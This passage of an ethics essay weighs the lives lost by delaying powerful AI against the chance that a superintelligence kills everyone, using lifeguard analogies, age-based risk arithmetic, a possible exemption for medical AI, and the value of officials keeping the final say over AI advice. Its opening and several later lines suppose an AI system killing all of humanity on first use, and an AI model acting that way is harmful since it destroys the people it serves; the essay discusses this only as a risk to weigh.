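The RAND study's case for using driverless cars early depended partly on improving them on the road. Driverless cars can also be withdrawn, and California could order Waymo off the freeways. If a superintelligence killed everyone on its first use, nobody would be left to improve or withdraw it, so this part of the case doesn't carry over to a system that might do that.

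### Preventing a rescue or refusing to impose a risk

A government that stops a company from building powerful AI might be preventing a rescue, which Hanser distinguishes from killing and letting die. A cancer patient is already in danger, and the government blocks something that might have saved her. But holding back a lifeguard prevents a rescue only if the lifeguard would have reached the swimmer. Since nobody knows whether the company would have found a cure, the government may only have taken away a chance of a cure. A company that delays its own launch doesn't stop anyone else from helping, so at most it lets the patient die.

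Launching powerful AI could also kill people who were in no immediate danger. A lifeguard might be able to reach a drowning swimmer only by driving a truck full of explosives across a crowded beach. A man who stops her prevents a rescue but also protects the crowd. Anyone who blames him for the swimmer's death has to show that the drive would have been safe enough.

Bostrom's patient accepts the danger of surgery for herself, but a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Replacing human drivers with safer cars can also put people at risk without their consent, but it can lower the risk for nearly everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that launching superintelligence early would be good for some people and bad for others. He thinks the old and the sick should generally want it sooner than the young and healthy.

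Suppose launching powerful AI now carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, and launching it in ten years carries a 5% chance. A man of 85 has a 20% chance of living another ten years, and a woman of 20 has a 99% chance. If AI would end all other deaths, he has a 90% chance of benefiting from an immediate launch but only a 19% chance if he waits (20% × 95%). Her chance rises from 90% to about 94% if she waits. If we add up their chances, waiting is better when there are at least 18 people like her for each person like him. On Frick's view, which compares individual claims and doesn't add them up, the old man has the stronger claim, and AI should be launched now.

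Supporters of faster AI development point to people who will die before a cure arrives, and opponents point to people AI might kill. Both groups are statistical lives, so a discount on statistical lives would apply to both, as it would with robotaxis.

The deaths would be distributed differently, however. A 0.73% chance of everyone dying comes to 60 million expected deaths, but the actual number would be either zero or 8.2 billion. Francis would treat that risk like 60 million separate deaths, since he thinks it doesn't matter whether deaths come together. Someone who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake would accept a longer delay to avoid the risk.

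### Exempting medical AI

A slowdown need not cover every kind of AI. A hospital can use the software from the Swedish breast-screening trial without anyone building superintelligence. A government could limit the training of the most powerful general systems while still allowing hospitals to buy tools like this and robotaxis to carry passengers. Those tools could then still save lives during the slowdown.

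Specialised medical AI would also reduce the number of lives lost while waiting for more powerful AI. If powerful AI would prevent six million deaths a year and specialised medical AI could prevent half of them, delaying powerful AI by a year would lead to three million additional deaths. The delay would break even in expected lives if it reduced the risk of AI killing everyone by about 0.04 percentage points.

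Bostrom's own model supports this argument. He imagines that we become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. If we then waited 50 years to make AI safer, the delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would today. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and he doubts that less advanced AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach patients. Those trials could also delay the first treatments that superintelligence discovers.

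A medical exemption would be hard to write for general systems. The AI that Reid Hoffman wants doctors to consult for second opinions can do many things besides medicine, so a company could describe almost any new model as medical. Bostrom also warns that specialised AI could help people make biological weapons, and a drug-design system might be able to do this. Exempting systems that hospitals already use, or tools that can do only one medical task, would be easier than exempting the training of any model with a medical purpose.

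Someone who thinks only superintelligence can cure ageing could still object to the slowdown. But they couldn't count patients whom existing tools might save as victims of the slowdown, the way Andreessen does in his claim about "any deceleration".

### Leaving large public decisions to AI

A government might also refuse to let AI make public decisions. Suppose a system could divide a national health budget in a way that saved 500 more lives a year than the officials' plan. The ministry could test it on past budgets and then try it in a few regions. If it kept doing better, officials who ignored it would be in a similar position to a hospital that declined a proven tool.

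People could follow the system's advice without giving it the final say. If they accepted nine-tenths of its improvements, about 50 more people would die each year than if they accepted them all. Keeping control would still be worth it if it also let them stop one mistake a century that would have killed 5,000 people. A minister who keeps the final say also remains answerable to voters, who may reasonably disagree with the system about how to weigh a longer life against relief from pain.

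It is much harder to test how well AI would decide whether to go to war. Wars are rare and differ greatly, and nobody can find out how many people would have died if a government had chosen otherwise. A leader who won't hand that decision to AI may be making a mistake, but no safety record like Waymo's shows that she is refusing a safer system.
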